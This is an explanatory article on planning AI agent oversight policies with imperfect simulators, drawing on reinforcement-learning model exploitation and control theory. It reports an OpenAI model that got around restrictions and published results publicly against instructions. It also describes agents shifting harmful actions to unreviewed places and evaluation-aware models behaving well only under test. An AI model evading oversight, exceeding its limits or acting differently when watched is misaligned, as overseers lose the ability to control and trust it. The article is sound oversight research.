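# Choosing how to oversee AI with a simulator that may be wrong

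## What it means to choose oversight with a simulator

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they divide it into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means continuously observing the system's behavior and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervening means changing what the system does next by blocking an action, replacing it, or handing the task to someone else.

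Oversight is harder with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. An overseer who cannot check everything an agent does needs an oversight policy, a rule for what to monitor, what to review and when to intervene, given what the overseer has seen so far. One way to find a good policy is to try out candidates in a simulator, meaning any model that predicts how the agent will behave under a given policy, and deploy the one that scores best. Simulators in this sense include test environments and recorded runs that an overseer replays under a different policy. Any of them can be wrong, and how much that matters depends on the kind of error.

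### Why overseers need a policy

Agents act faster than people can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study of practitioners in which one developer saved a few hundred lines of changes to a codebase each week before coding agents, and between 10,000 and 20,000 after. Another developer described a backlog of changes waiting for review. The volume grows with the number of agents working together, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats output that outpaces review as a principal cause of failed oversight. Reviewers faced with this much output start to trust it, then tire of it, and over time may lose the skill to judge it.

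Asking a person to approve every step does not help much. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports that users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 13.6% figure may understate the care people take at work, because the testers worked in a vendor's environment with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing prompts with an automated check. Still, it fits with other evidence. Of the 290 reports about agents and files collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involve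 users who had switched approval off altogether because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session.

So overseers have to choose which actions to review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Someone must then decide what counts as high impact and how much uncertainty is enough. Automated monitors don't remove the need for such decisions. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind: probes that read a model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.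 Someone must still choose how suspicious a case has to look before it moves up a layer.

The direct way to compare two policies is to run both and count what goes wrong. This can be difficult with agents. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an agent's mistakes may be harmful or irreversible, and testing multi-step behavior costs so much more than testing single answers that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage. Still, a trial in real use can find problems that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that worked for very long stretches, which OpenAI staff used internally with limits and monitoring. The model got around restrictions that earlier models had accepted, and it once published results in a public code repository after being told to post them only to an internal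 channel. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions, and tested it on replays of the environments where the problems had occurred. It restored limited access after those tests. The trial revealed the problems through real incidents, and the replays let OpenAI test the monitor without causing more.

### The procedure in five steps

Planning oversight in a simulator comes down to the following sequence.

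1. Collect behavior. Run the agent, or record it at work, and label which of its actions did harm.
2. Fit or build a simulator. This can be a statistical model, a test environment, or the recorded runs themselves.
3. Define a cost. It usually combines missed harms with reviewers' time, or sets a target for one and minimizes the other.
4. Search over policies. Score many candidates in the simulator and keep the one with the lowest cost.
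5. Deploy the winner.

The closest published match is *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents READY, a framework for deciding whether a company can put an agent to work on a given job and under how much supervision. The test case is a medical audit. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. Each policy being compared is a confidence threshold. If the agent's confidence reaches the threshold, its answer is accepted. Otherwise, the case goes to a clinician.

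Two formulas then do most of the work. Let *c* be the share of cases that a threshold lets through without review, *a* the agent's success rate on those cases, and *h* the rate at which human review gets the remaining cases right. The reliability of agent and clinicians together is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h,

and the cost per case is the price of running the agent plus the price of a review times (1 − c). Lowering the threshold saves reviews and usually lets more errors through. READY looks for the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, freezes it, and checks it on cases that played no part in the choice. An average above the target is not enough to pass. The lower end of a statistical confidence range has to clear the target as well.

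Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, had nearly the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. The amount of oversight a system needs depends not only on its accuracy but also on whether its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A weakness of the method is that it relies on *h*, the review success rate, which the analyst has to assume if nobody carried out the reviews, as may happen in a retrospective study. READY therefore reports the lowest review success rate at which the chosen policy would still pass.

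Replaying saved runs is valid here because the clinician looks at the case only after the agent has finished, so a different threshold could not have changed what the agent did. When an overseer can correct or stop the agent partway through, changing the policy changes what happens afterwards, and Chatrath and colleagues say one must then run each candidate policy or simulate it properly.

Off-policy evaluation is judging one policy from data collected under another. It depends on coverage, which means that the data include every choice the new policy would make, in the situations where it would make it. If a company has only reviewed database writes, its logs contain no verdicts on file edits, so no statistical method can determine from those logs how many harms a review of file edits would find.

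### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 2,000 are database writes and 8,000 are file edits. Reviewers have time to check 2,000 actions a day, and a review catches any harm. The overseer's simulator predicts 20 harmful writes and 4 harmful edits a day.

Reviewing every write uses the whole budget and catches all 20 harmful writes, so the simulator predicts that 4 of the 24 harmful actions each day will be missed. Reviewing a random 20% of all actions uses the same budget but catches an average of 4.8 harmful actions and misses 19.2. On this forecast, reviewing every write is clearly the better choice.

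If harmful actions move to wherever review is absent, all 24 turn up among the edits. Reviewing the writes then misses all of them, while the random review still reaches a fifth of the edits and misses 19.2. The random review is now better, even though the simulator may have been exactly right about the days on which the overseer collected the data. An overseer who compared the two policies by their worst outcomes would have picked the random review at the start. The ranking reverses only if the shift is large. If a share *f* of the harmful writes moves to the edits, reviewing the writes misses 4 + 20*f*, which exceeds 19.2 only when *f* is above 0.76.

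A simulator can also be badly wrong and still lead the overseer to the best policy. Suppose no harmful actions move, but the edits held 40 of them all along, ten times the simulator's figure. Reviewing the writes then misses 40 harms a day instead of the expected 4. It is still the best policy because one write in 100 is harmful, against one edit in 200, so reviewing a write finds twice as many harmful actions on average. The choice would change only if the edits held more than 80 harmful actions.

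| Missed harms per day | Simulator's forecast | Edits really hold 40 harms | Harms move to where review is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every write | 4 | 40 | 24 |
| Review a random 20% | 19.2 | 48 | 19.2 |

The usual measure of such damage is regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy does in reality than the best available one. With 40 harmful edits the regret is zero, although the forecast was off by 36. When the harms move, the regret is 4.8 a day relative to the random review, although the forecast for reviewing the writes was off by only 20. If the simulator's estimate for every policy is within some margin of the truth, the regret cannot exceed twice that margin, because the estimate is at most one margin too low for the chosen policy and one margin too high for the best one. The actual regret is often far below this limit, because only errors that change the order of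 the policies lead to a worse choice.

The assumption that a review catches any harm is optimistic, since Anthropic found that the testers caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions they looked at. At that rate, reviewing the writes would miss about 21.3 harms a day, and the random review would miss about 23.3. Reviewing the writes still misses fewer harms, but the choice of policy now matters much less than the quality of the reviews.

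### Four ways to be wrong

The most familiar problem is noise in the estimates. Suppose the overseer had estimated the harm rates by auditing 100 writes and 100 edits. If 1% of writes are harmful, there is a 37% chance that the audit finds no harmful writes and so gives no reason to favor the writes. With 1,000 of each, that chance is below one in 10,000. More data reduces noise, but searching over policies makes it worse, because the policy that scores best among hundreds is likely to be one whose estimate was too favorable. This is why READY tests its frozen policy on fresh cases, and why any later change to the policy requires another fresh set.

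A simulator is misspecified when its predictions differ from reality in a way that more data of the same kind will not correct. For example, a simulator that rates each action separately will miss harm that comes only from the sequence. OpenAI describes a run in which each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. An overseer could label any number of single actions without finding that harm. The result is a sim-to-real gap, a difference between behavior or performance in the simulator and in actual use. A gap can also open over time as one model replaces another. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehavior and found many of them weakening in frontier models, some faster than expected. A catch rate measured on last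 year's agent may therefore overstate how often the monitor would catch misbehavior by this year's agent.

The simulator can also make correct predictions about the wrong quantity. Suppose reviewers in the example see each action only after it has taken effect, and can easily undo a harmful edit but not a harmful write. The simulator still correctly predicts what reviewers will find, but reviewing every write prevents no harm, while using the same 2,000 reviews on edits would prevent one harm a day. The overseer should have minimized the harms that are not undone instead of the harms that reviewers don't see. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about failure scores, which estimate how likely an agent is to fail if it carries on. Two agents can have equal scores even if a stronger system could rescue the first and nobody could rescue the second,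 so intervening whenever the score is high wastes effort on the second.

The benefit of ranking cases by how much a reviewer's answer should improve the decision depends on the payoffs. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compares this ranking with one that ignores what the reviewer might add, using review budgets of 5% to 50% of cases. The first ranking did better at every budget under one set of payoffs but had no systematic advantage under another.

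The overseer also has to decide how to measure harm. Anthropic's scale for grading agents' actions rates deleting rows from a production database 7 out of 10 and overwriting a scratch file 0, so a plain count of harmful actions can give very unequal actions the same weight. In the example, weighting actions by severity would only strengthen the case for reviewing the writes. Disagreement over labels is harder to fix. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The reviewers were simulated, so the figure is only a rough guide to how far real reviewers would differ, but an overseer who takes labels from one person builds that person's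 tolerance for risk into the measure of harm.

Lastly, behavior may change because the policy changed. The first policy in the example fails for this reason, and we cannot detect the change from logs collected under the old policy, however many we have. Even an agent that isn't scheming will move its actions from watched places to unwatched ones if it is blocked and looks for another way to finish its task. The change can also be an improvement. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. An agent with aims of its own might go further and choose a best response, the action that best serves its aims given what the overseer does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) randomizes its audits to account for such an agent.

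An agent's behavior can depend on whether it thinks it might be in a simulator. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies a game in which a tester may run an agent in simulation several times and deploys it only if it behaved well each time. The agent cannot remember how often it has acted, so if it would rather act badly, it has a reason to hold back in case this is the test. This problem arises in practice with models that recognize when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Such models may behave well in the simulator partly because it is a simulator.

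A policy also affects how reviewers behave. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When that number was 25, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% through, the best result available. A simulator that kept the reviewer's reliability fixed would have recommended sending everything. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to people, so the exact optimum means little, but the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests the direction is right.

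### Where the evidence comes from

Little published work plans AI oversight in a simulator all the way from recorded behavior, through a search over policies, to live use. READY goes furthest, but its last step is a test on held-out benchmark cases, not live use in a hospital. Most of the evidence comes from studies of parts of the procedure or from other fields.

Some of the partial work concerns how to allocate a limited number of tests or audits. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji (2026) studied which test scenarios to run when trials are scarce, comparing policies by replaying 824 recorded trials of a simulated airline service desk. With 50 trials, a policy that weighed the impact of failures and learned as it went found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The advantage shrank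 as the number of trials grew. *BRA-Audit* (2026) gives a method for planning, before a group of agents starts work, which of their intermediate results to check with a limited number of audits.

In other studies, a simulator stands in for people or organizations that nobody has yet observed. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) proposes learning when to alert a human overseer by training against a model of where people look on a screen. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compares ways of governing fleets of agents across three synthetic healthcare organizations because, as the paper states, there were no data from real deployments of its scheme. Such results follow from the simulator's assumptions, and without real data nobody can tell which of those assumptions matter.

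In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent and its overseer learn together. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the overseer chooses whether to trust or check. On a small grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to check there, and they finished the task without any violations. The overseer can change an action only when the agent has asked, so the model suits an agent that makes unintentional mistakes. It doesn't cover the agent in the example, which takes harmful actions where nobody is looking.

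Seven cases supply firmer evidence. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, have long seen planners exploit the errors of a learned model. Control engineering has a famous controller that is optimal for its model but has no guaranteed margin of safety. Three cases concern AI systems directly: OpenAI's simulated deployments, a comparison of replayed logs with randomized reviews, and the decision of when to take over from an agent. The remaining two, inspections on a known schedule and security patrols planned using a model of the attacker, involve people who can watch the overseer and adjust.

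## Planning in a learned model in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing an action in each situation, so an oversight policy is one kind. Model-based methods first use recorded experience to fit a model that predicts what each action leads to and how much reward follows. A planner then searches the model for the policy that collects the most reward. Planning oversight in a simulator follows the same procedure and has the same appeal, because a bad policy that could break a real robot does no damage inside the model.

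A learned model predicts too much reward for some policies and too little for others, so a planner that picks the policy with the highest predicted reward tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this model exploitation and consider it a primary challenge for robots that plan in learned models.

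### The optimizer's curse

A planner can have this problem even if its model is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked.

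The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose an overseer compares 10 equally good policies, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one. The best-looking policy will look about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is, or about 2.51 if there are 100 policies. If the noise in a forecast of missed harms has a standard deviation of 2 a day, the best-looking of 100 equally good policies will miss about 5 more harms a day than forecast.

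When the options' true values differ, the best option often wins because it is better, so the winner's expected shortfall from its estimate is smaller, but it shrinks slowly. With three equally good options, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected shortfall is still 0.54, although the best option wins 73% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader alerted them to an error in their simulation.

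This disappointment differs from regret, which is zero for any choice among equally good policies, but the two are related. In *SAFER*, a study of automated driving, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model is right on average about each policy, it overestimates the chosen policy on average by at least the expected regret. The planner picks the policy with the highest score, so that score is at least as high as the best policy's score, which is correct on average. The chosen policy's average score is therefore at least the best policy's true value. Subtracting the chosen policy's average true value from both sides gives the result.

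Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest case, an estimate's distance from the average shrinks by the factor

k = (variance of the true values) / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise).

If all estimates are equally noisy, this adjustment corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some are noisier than others, the choice can change. Suppose the true values have a variance of 1. One policy looks 3 units better than average with a noise variance of 4, and another looks 2 units better with a noise variance of 0.5. After the adjustment they are 0.6 and 1.33 units better, so the second policy ranks first. The method requires knowing how large the errors are. An analyst can work this out from the data for sampling noise, but not for errors caused by a misspecified simulator.

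### Regret depends on two errors

For any policy, let *J* be its score in the model, *V* its real value, and *e* = *J* − *V* the model's error. Let *c* be the policy that the planner chooses and *b* the one that is really best. Replacing each *V* with *J* − *e* gives

regret = V(b) − V(c) = e(c) − e(b) − [J(c) − J(b)].

The term in square brackets is the chosen policy's lead in the model. It cannot be negative, since the planner chose the highest score. Therefore

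regret ≤ e(c) − e(b) ≤ |e(c)| + |e(b)|.

Qu and colleagues state this bound for a driving planner, but the argument holds for any search. In the earlier example, where harms move to the unreviewed edits, the simulator was off by 20 harms a day for reviewing every write and by 0 for the random review, so the regret is at most 20. The actual regret was 4.8, because the simulator predicted 15.2 fewer harms a day under the chosen policy than under the other, and the error of 20 exceeded that predicted lead by 4.8.

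The model can be badly wrong about every other candidate without affecting this bound. But nobody knows which policy is best, so in practice the model has to be reasonably accurate about every policy that might be. An overseer can measure only one of the two errors directly, by deploying the chosen policy and counting what goes wrong. The search also selects for policies whose error is large and favorable, so *e(c)* is not a typical error.

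### Why small errors grow over a long plan

A model usually predicts one step at a time, and the planner chains these predictions together. The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 1998, limits how far the resulting forecast can be from the truth. It makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is the standard formal problem of the field, a Markov decision process or MDP.
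- Rewards are known and lie between 0 and some maximum, *R*.
- A reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1.
- For every action in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true probability.

Under these assumptions, the model's forecast for every policy is within

γ · ε · R / (1 − γ)²

of the policy's real value. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the planner, its horizon. At each of those steps, there is a chance of at most ε that reality departs from the model's prediction. Once it has departed, the forecast may be wrong about all the reward that follows, which can again be worth a full horizon of steps. The two factors multiply, so the possible error grows with the square of the horizon.

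If ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a horizon of about 10 steps, the forecast can be off by 0.09*R*, or 0.9% of the largest possible total reward. With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps, the error can reach 9.9*R*, or 9.9% of the largest possible total. Ibarz and colleagues describe this error growth in a robot, where a model may predict each single step well, but the predicted and real movements can quickly diverge after the robot touches something.

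*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the lemma for models estimated from data. This version assumes *n* observations of every action in every state, and its bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as much data halves the bound. An overseer cannot count on that coverage or on the error continuing to shrink, because the logs may not include every action in every state, and in a misspecified model ε stops shrinking at some point however large *n* becomes.

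### Planner overfitting

Two older studies tested these ideas on problems small enough to compare the planner's choice with the best choice. In the first, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues tested whether a planner with an inaccurate model should look less far ahead than the task requires. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. For each problem, they collected 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of 10 random actions, fitted a model to them, and planned in it with discount factors from 0 up to the true value of 0.99. They then measured how much worse each plan performed than the best policy in the real problem.

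The loss was U-shaped as a function of the planning horizon. Planning with a very short horizon ignored later rewards, and planning with the full horizon relied too much on the model. The best horizon lay in between and moved toward the full horizon with more data. In a related test, the plans looked better in the fitted model as the horizon grew, even while their real results got worse.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. A planner that looks only one step ahead can return just one policy, the one that takes the highest immediate reward. As the horizon grows, more policies can rank first, depending on what the model predicts. With 10 states and 2 actions, their theorem puts the number at 256 or more of the 1,024 possible policies. When more policies can rank first, there are more chances for one to do so because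 of an error, as in the optimizer's curse.

Arumugam and colleagues named the problem planner overfitting, reproduced the result, and found the same pattern with two other ways of restricting the search. One was to plan as if some actions would be random, which makes it harder for the planner to exploit fine details of the model. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data increased.

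The other used Lunar Lander, a game in which a program steers a spacecraft to a soft landing. The researchers trained a small neural network on 40,000 recorded episodes of 200 steps to predict the craft's movement. They then trained policies inside that model, using networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units, and averaged the results over 40 runs. Larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but their scores in the real game fell once they had more than about 250 units. The model had up to 8 million steps to learn from, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the cause. More plausibly, the model was too small to represent the game, or the larger policies reached situations that weren't in the recordings.

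The mathematical bounds explain the direction of these results better than their size. For the random problems, the best choice under the bound is to look only one step ahead with fewer than 50,000 observations per action and to use the full horizon with more than 900,000. In the experiments, an intermediate horizon worked best with a few hundred observations in total. An overseer could use such a bound to see why a simpler policy might be safer, but would have to test policies to find out how simple to make them.

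### A planner that drives

Learned models have since become far more capable, and planners still exploit them. Qu and colleagues' driving system, SAFER, uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a traffic scene will unfold under a given sequence of actions. Every tenth of a second, the planner scores 270 possible sequences covering the next 1.6 seconds, blends the best ones into a plan and carries out the plan's first action.

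Recordings of good driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them learns little about what leads to one. Qu and colleagues therefore collected bad driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, by using partly trained programs and adding scripted mistakes such as braking too late. This produced 22 million steps of driving with about 30,000 collisions. An expert program labeled each step with what it would have done. The researchers then tested several versions of the system on 76 routes, three times each. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

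| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Plans in the world model | 0.62 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Adds a penalty for predicted collisions | 0.70 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Also learns from its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Also trains on more pedestrian encounters | 0.80 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

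Planning in the world model did not significantly improve on imitation. The car completed more of each route but ran more than four times as many red lights. The improvement came from the collision penalty and from new data gathered where the planner drove. The last step made collisions rarer, but the car got stuck more often, and the rise in the overall score was not significant.

In the final tests, the car had 68 collisions while moving. The model's median estimate of the probability that the current plan would lead to a collision stayed below 2% until impact. An earlier version of the model, tested on recorded collisions by other drivers, gave more than 95% of them a probability above one half during the last second. That version had an advantage, because its training data included those recordings. But a large difference is still to be expected, because the planner rejects plans that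 the model rates as dangerous, so most of the remaining crashes are ones the model failed to predict.

All of this driving took place in a simulator, with a perfect overhead view of the scene. Planning in a learned model can still perform well. DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a world model, scored 0.82 on the same routes after training on the same data, statistically indistinguishable from SAFER's 0.80.

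### What the remedies cost

Shorter horizons limit how far errors can build up, but they leave out late consequences. In Jiang and colleagues' bound, reducing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the multiplier on model error 100 times smaller. The same change could lose up to 90% of the largest possible reward if everything important happens late. The actual loss depends on the task, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and of the movement between states that limit it when the model is accurate.

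The planning horizon can vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that learns how quickly errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may help most when the program sees only part of the situation, as does someone overseeing an AI agent. SAFER looks only 1.6 seconds ahead but adds an estimate of how well an expert would do from there. This estimate accounts for later consequences, but it is also learned and can be wrong.

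An **ensemble** is a set of models trained on the same data from different starting points. If their predictions for a plan differ, the data probably contain little information about it, and the planner can give its score less weight. Training and running several models takes more computation, and the uncertainty estimates may be poor. Ibarz and colleagues say accurate estimates are particularly hard to get from neural networks. The models may also agree and be wrong, since the same design and data can lead them all to the same mistake.

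**Penalties for straying from the data** lower a plan's score as the model becomes less certain or as the plan departs from recorded behavior. Ibarz and colleagues found that keeping a robot's plans close to the data was particularly effective when the model covered only a small number of recorded movements. Qu and colleagues point out that this kind of pessimism also rules out any improvement that lies outside the data. A more pessimistic approach is to plan for the least favorable model that fits the evidence, and control engineers have built whole methods on it. The collision penalty in SAFER instead lowers the score of plans that the model predicts will end in a crash, so it gives no protection where the model wrongly predicts safety.

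**Gathering new data where the planner goes** targets the model's errors directly. When a bad plan fails, the failure enters the training data and the planner stops choosing that plan. SAFER's driving score rose by 0.07 after about 28 hours of its own simulated driving. The gain did not extend to two towns where it had never trained, so data from one setting may not correct the model in another. The gain also depended on which parts of the model were updated. When Qu and colleagues updated only the movement predictions, and not the estimates of reward and collision risk, the score rose by just 0.02, which was not significant. The main drawback of this method is that the system has to carry out plans based on a faulty model. Ibarz and colleagues list falls, collisions and damaged hardware among the results of letting real robots explore.

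### When optimism pays

Besides missing improvements, a pessimistic planner avoids actions that its model wrongly predicts will go badly, so it never collects the evidence that would correct those predictions. An optimistic planner instead tries actions that might turn out well.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) presents a practical version of optimistic planning. Its model predicts a range of possible outcomes for each step instead of a single outcome. The planner chooses actions as if it could also choose the most favorable outcome within each range. If those outcomes occur, the program has found a good policy. Otherwise, the attempt produces data where the model was uncertain, which narrows the range.

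In one test, the planner had to swing a pendulum upright, with a reward only for reaching the top and a penalty for effort. Without the penalty, every method succeeded. With a small penalty, a planner that maximized the average prediction succeeded only some of the time, and with a larger one, only the optimistic planner succeeded reliably. The others learned to save effort by leaving the pendulum hanging. Optimism also sped up learning in Half-Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner must move as fast as possible. It made no difference in two robot-arm tasks whose rewards gave steady guidance toward the goal.

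Curi and colleagues also prove that, for some kinds of model, the average regret per attempt approaches zero as attempts accumulate. The proof requires the true outcomes to lie within the model's ranges with high probability, which is not guaranteed if the model is misspecified. The limit on total regret can also grow exponentially with the number of steps in an attempt. Most importantly, the program returns to a known starting state after every attempt, so a failed swing wastes only that attempt.

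### What carries over to oversight

Testing the winning policy on fresh cases, as READY does, corrects for the optimizer's curse but not for an error that the old and fresh cases share. If both sets come from the same test environment, neither will reveal an agent that behaves differently in real use. The driving results also suggest looking for missed harms where the simulator predicts safety, because many of them will be there if the policy sends reviewers wherever the simulator predicts danger.

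A policy with dozens of separately tuned thresholds resembles the large networks in Lunar Lander, since it has many ways to fit the simulator's mistakes. With little data, a simpler rule may do better in practice even if it scores worse in the simulator. Shortening the horizon is harder to recommend, because simulating only a few steps ahead would miss harm that builds up over a long sequence, as in the run that OpenAI described. Replanning after each observation avoids part of this problem, because the overseer starts each forecast from what the agent has actually done.

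Learning from failure is the hardest remedy to transfer to AI oversight. When a car crashes or a pendulum falls, the failure is recorded in the program's data. When an agent does harm in an action that nobody reviews, the overseer may never hear of it, so the errors in the model and the review policy go uncorrected. An overseer who optimistically leaves a class of actions unreviewed therefore risks irreversible damage and may not get the data that would justify the risk. One way around this is to stage failures in advance, as SAFER does. An overseer could run deliberately flawed agents in a sealed test environment and record what they do, although their failures may differ from those of the agent in real use.

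Optimism about the value of a review is much safer. Checking actions that the simulator predicts are harmless takes reviewers' time and lets some harms through elsewhere, but the verdicts show whether the simulator is right. In the earlier example, moving 100 of the 2,000 daily reviews from writes to randomly chosen edits would let through about one more harmful write a day. Over 30 days, reviewers would expect to find one or two harmful edits if the simulator is right, and about nine if all the harms have moved to edits.

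## The optimal controller with no safety margin

Planners in learned models usually exploit large errors or many small ones, but sometimes one small error is enough to cause failure. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG regulators, a class of optimal controllers, have no guaranteed safety margin. It gives an example of a controller that is optimal for its model but fails if a single number in the model is slightly off.

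### Feedback, gain and stability

A feedback controller measures how far a system deviates from a target and acts to reduce the deviation, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The controller's gain is the size of its correction per unit of deviation. The system's input gain is how strongly it responds to each unit of correction. The loop formed by the controller and the system is stable if deviations die out and unstable if they grow.

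Suppose that once a minute a controller makes the correction that would remove the whole deviation if its model were right. If the system responds *m* times as strongly as the model predicts, each correction multiplies the deviation by 1 − *m*. With *m* = 1.5, a deviation of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5, and keeps shrinking. With *m* = 2.1, it becomes −11, then 12.1, and keeps growing. The deviation shrinks toward zero for any *m* between 0 and 2. Engineers call such a range the gain margin, and they want it to be wide because a real system's response changes with wear, load and temperature.

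Doyle studied the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, the optimal controller for a linear system with normally distributed noise and a penalty that grows with the square of the deviations and of the control effort. Safonov and Athans had recently shown that if the controller can measure the system's whole state, it is guaranteed to tolerate at least a twofold error in gain. But sensors usually measure only part of the state, so an estimator has to work out the rest by running a model alongside the real system and correcting it toward the measurements. Doyle asked whether any safety margin is still guaranteed when the controller relies on an estimator.

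### Doyle's example

The system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which the controller should keep near zero:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m · u + w

Here *u* is the controller's command, *w* is a random disturbance, and *m* is the true input gain divided by the modeled one, so the model has *m* = 1. Without control, deviations grow exponentially. The only sensor reads x₁, with some noise. The optimal command is −*f* times the sum of the two estimates. The estimator compares each sensor reading with its own estimate of x₁ and adds *d* times the difference to the rate of change of both estimates. The two gains are

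f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where *q* is the penalty on deviations and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbance.

Doyle worked out how deviations evolve in the whole loop and found that stability requires both of these to be positive:

1 + (1 − m) · f · d

d + f − 4 + 2 · (m − 1) · f · d

If *f* = *d* = 10, the first condition becomes *m* < 1.01, so the loop is unstable if the true gain is more than 1% higher than the modeled one. With *f* = *d* = 100, an excess of just over 0.01% is enough. When both gains are 10, the second condition requires *m* > 0.92, and the complete stability test raises that limit to about 0.93. Since both gains always exceed 4, no choice of *q* and σ keeps this loop stable when the true gain is more than 6.25% above the modeled one.

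The 1% limit can be checked by hand. Let *m* = 1.01, x₁ = 101 and x₂ = −101, and let the estimates be 100 and −110. The estimates add up to −10, so the command is 100. Without noise, x₁ changes at a rate of 101 − 101 = 0, and x₂ at −101 + 1.01 × 100 = 0. The model alone would lower both estimates at a rate of 10, but the sensor correction of 10 × (101 − 100) cancels this. All four values therefore stay constant, and the system remains 101 units from its target even though the estimate of x₁ is within 1% of the truth. With *m* = 1.02, such a deviation doubles about every 16 units of time.

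The weakness comes from the estimator's reliance on the model. If the controller could measure both variables directly, the same gain of 10 would keep the loop stable for any *m* above 0.2. Tests inside the model would not reveal the problem, because they would all use *m* = 1, where this controller is optimal.

Engineers often tried to make such controllers less sensitive by penalizing deviations more heavily or assuming stronger disturbances. In this example, both changes raise the gains and shrink the margin. Doyle claimed only that no guarantee covers all LQG designs, not that every design is fragile. Designers therefore have to test the margin of each one.

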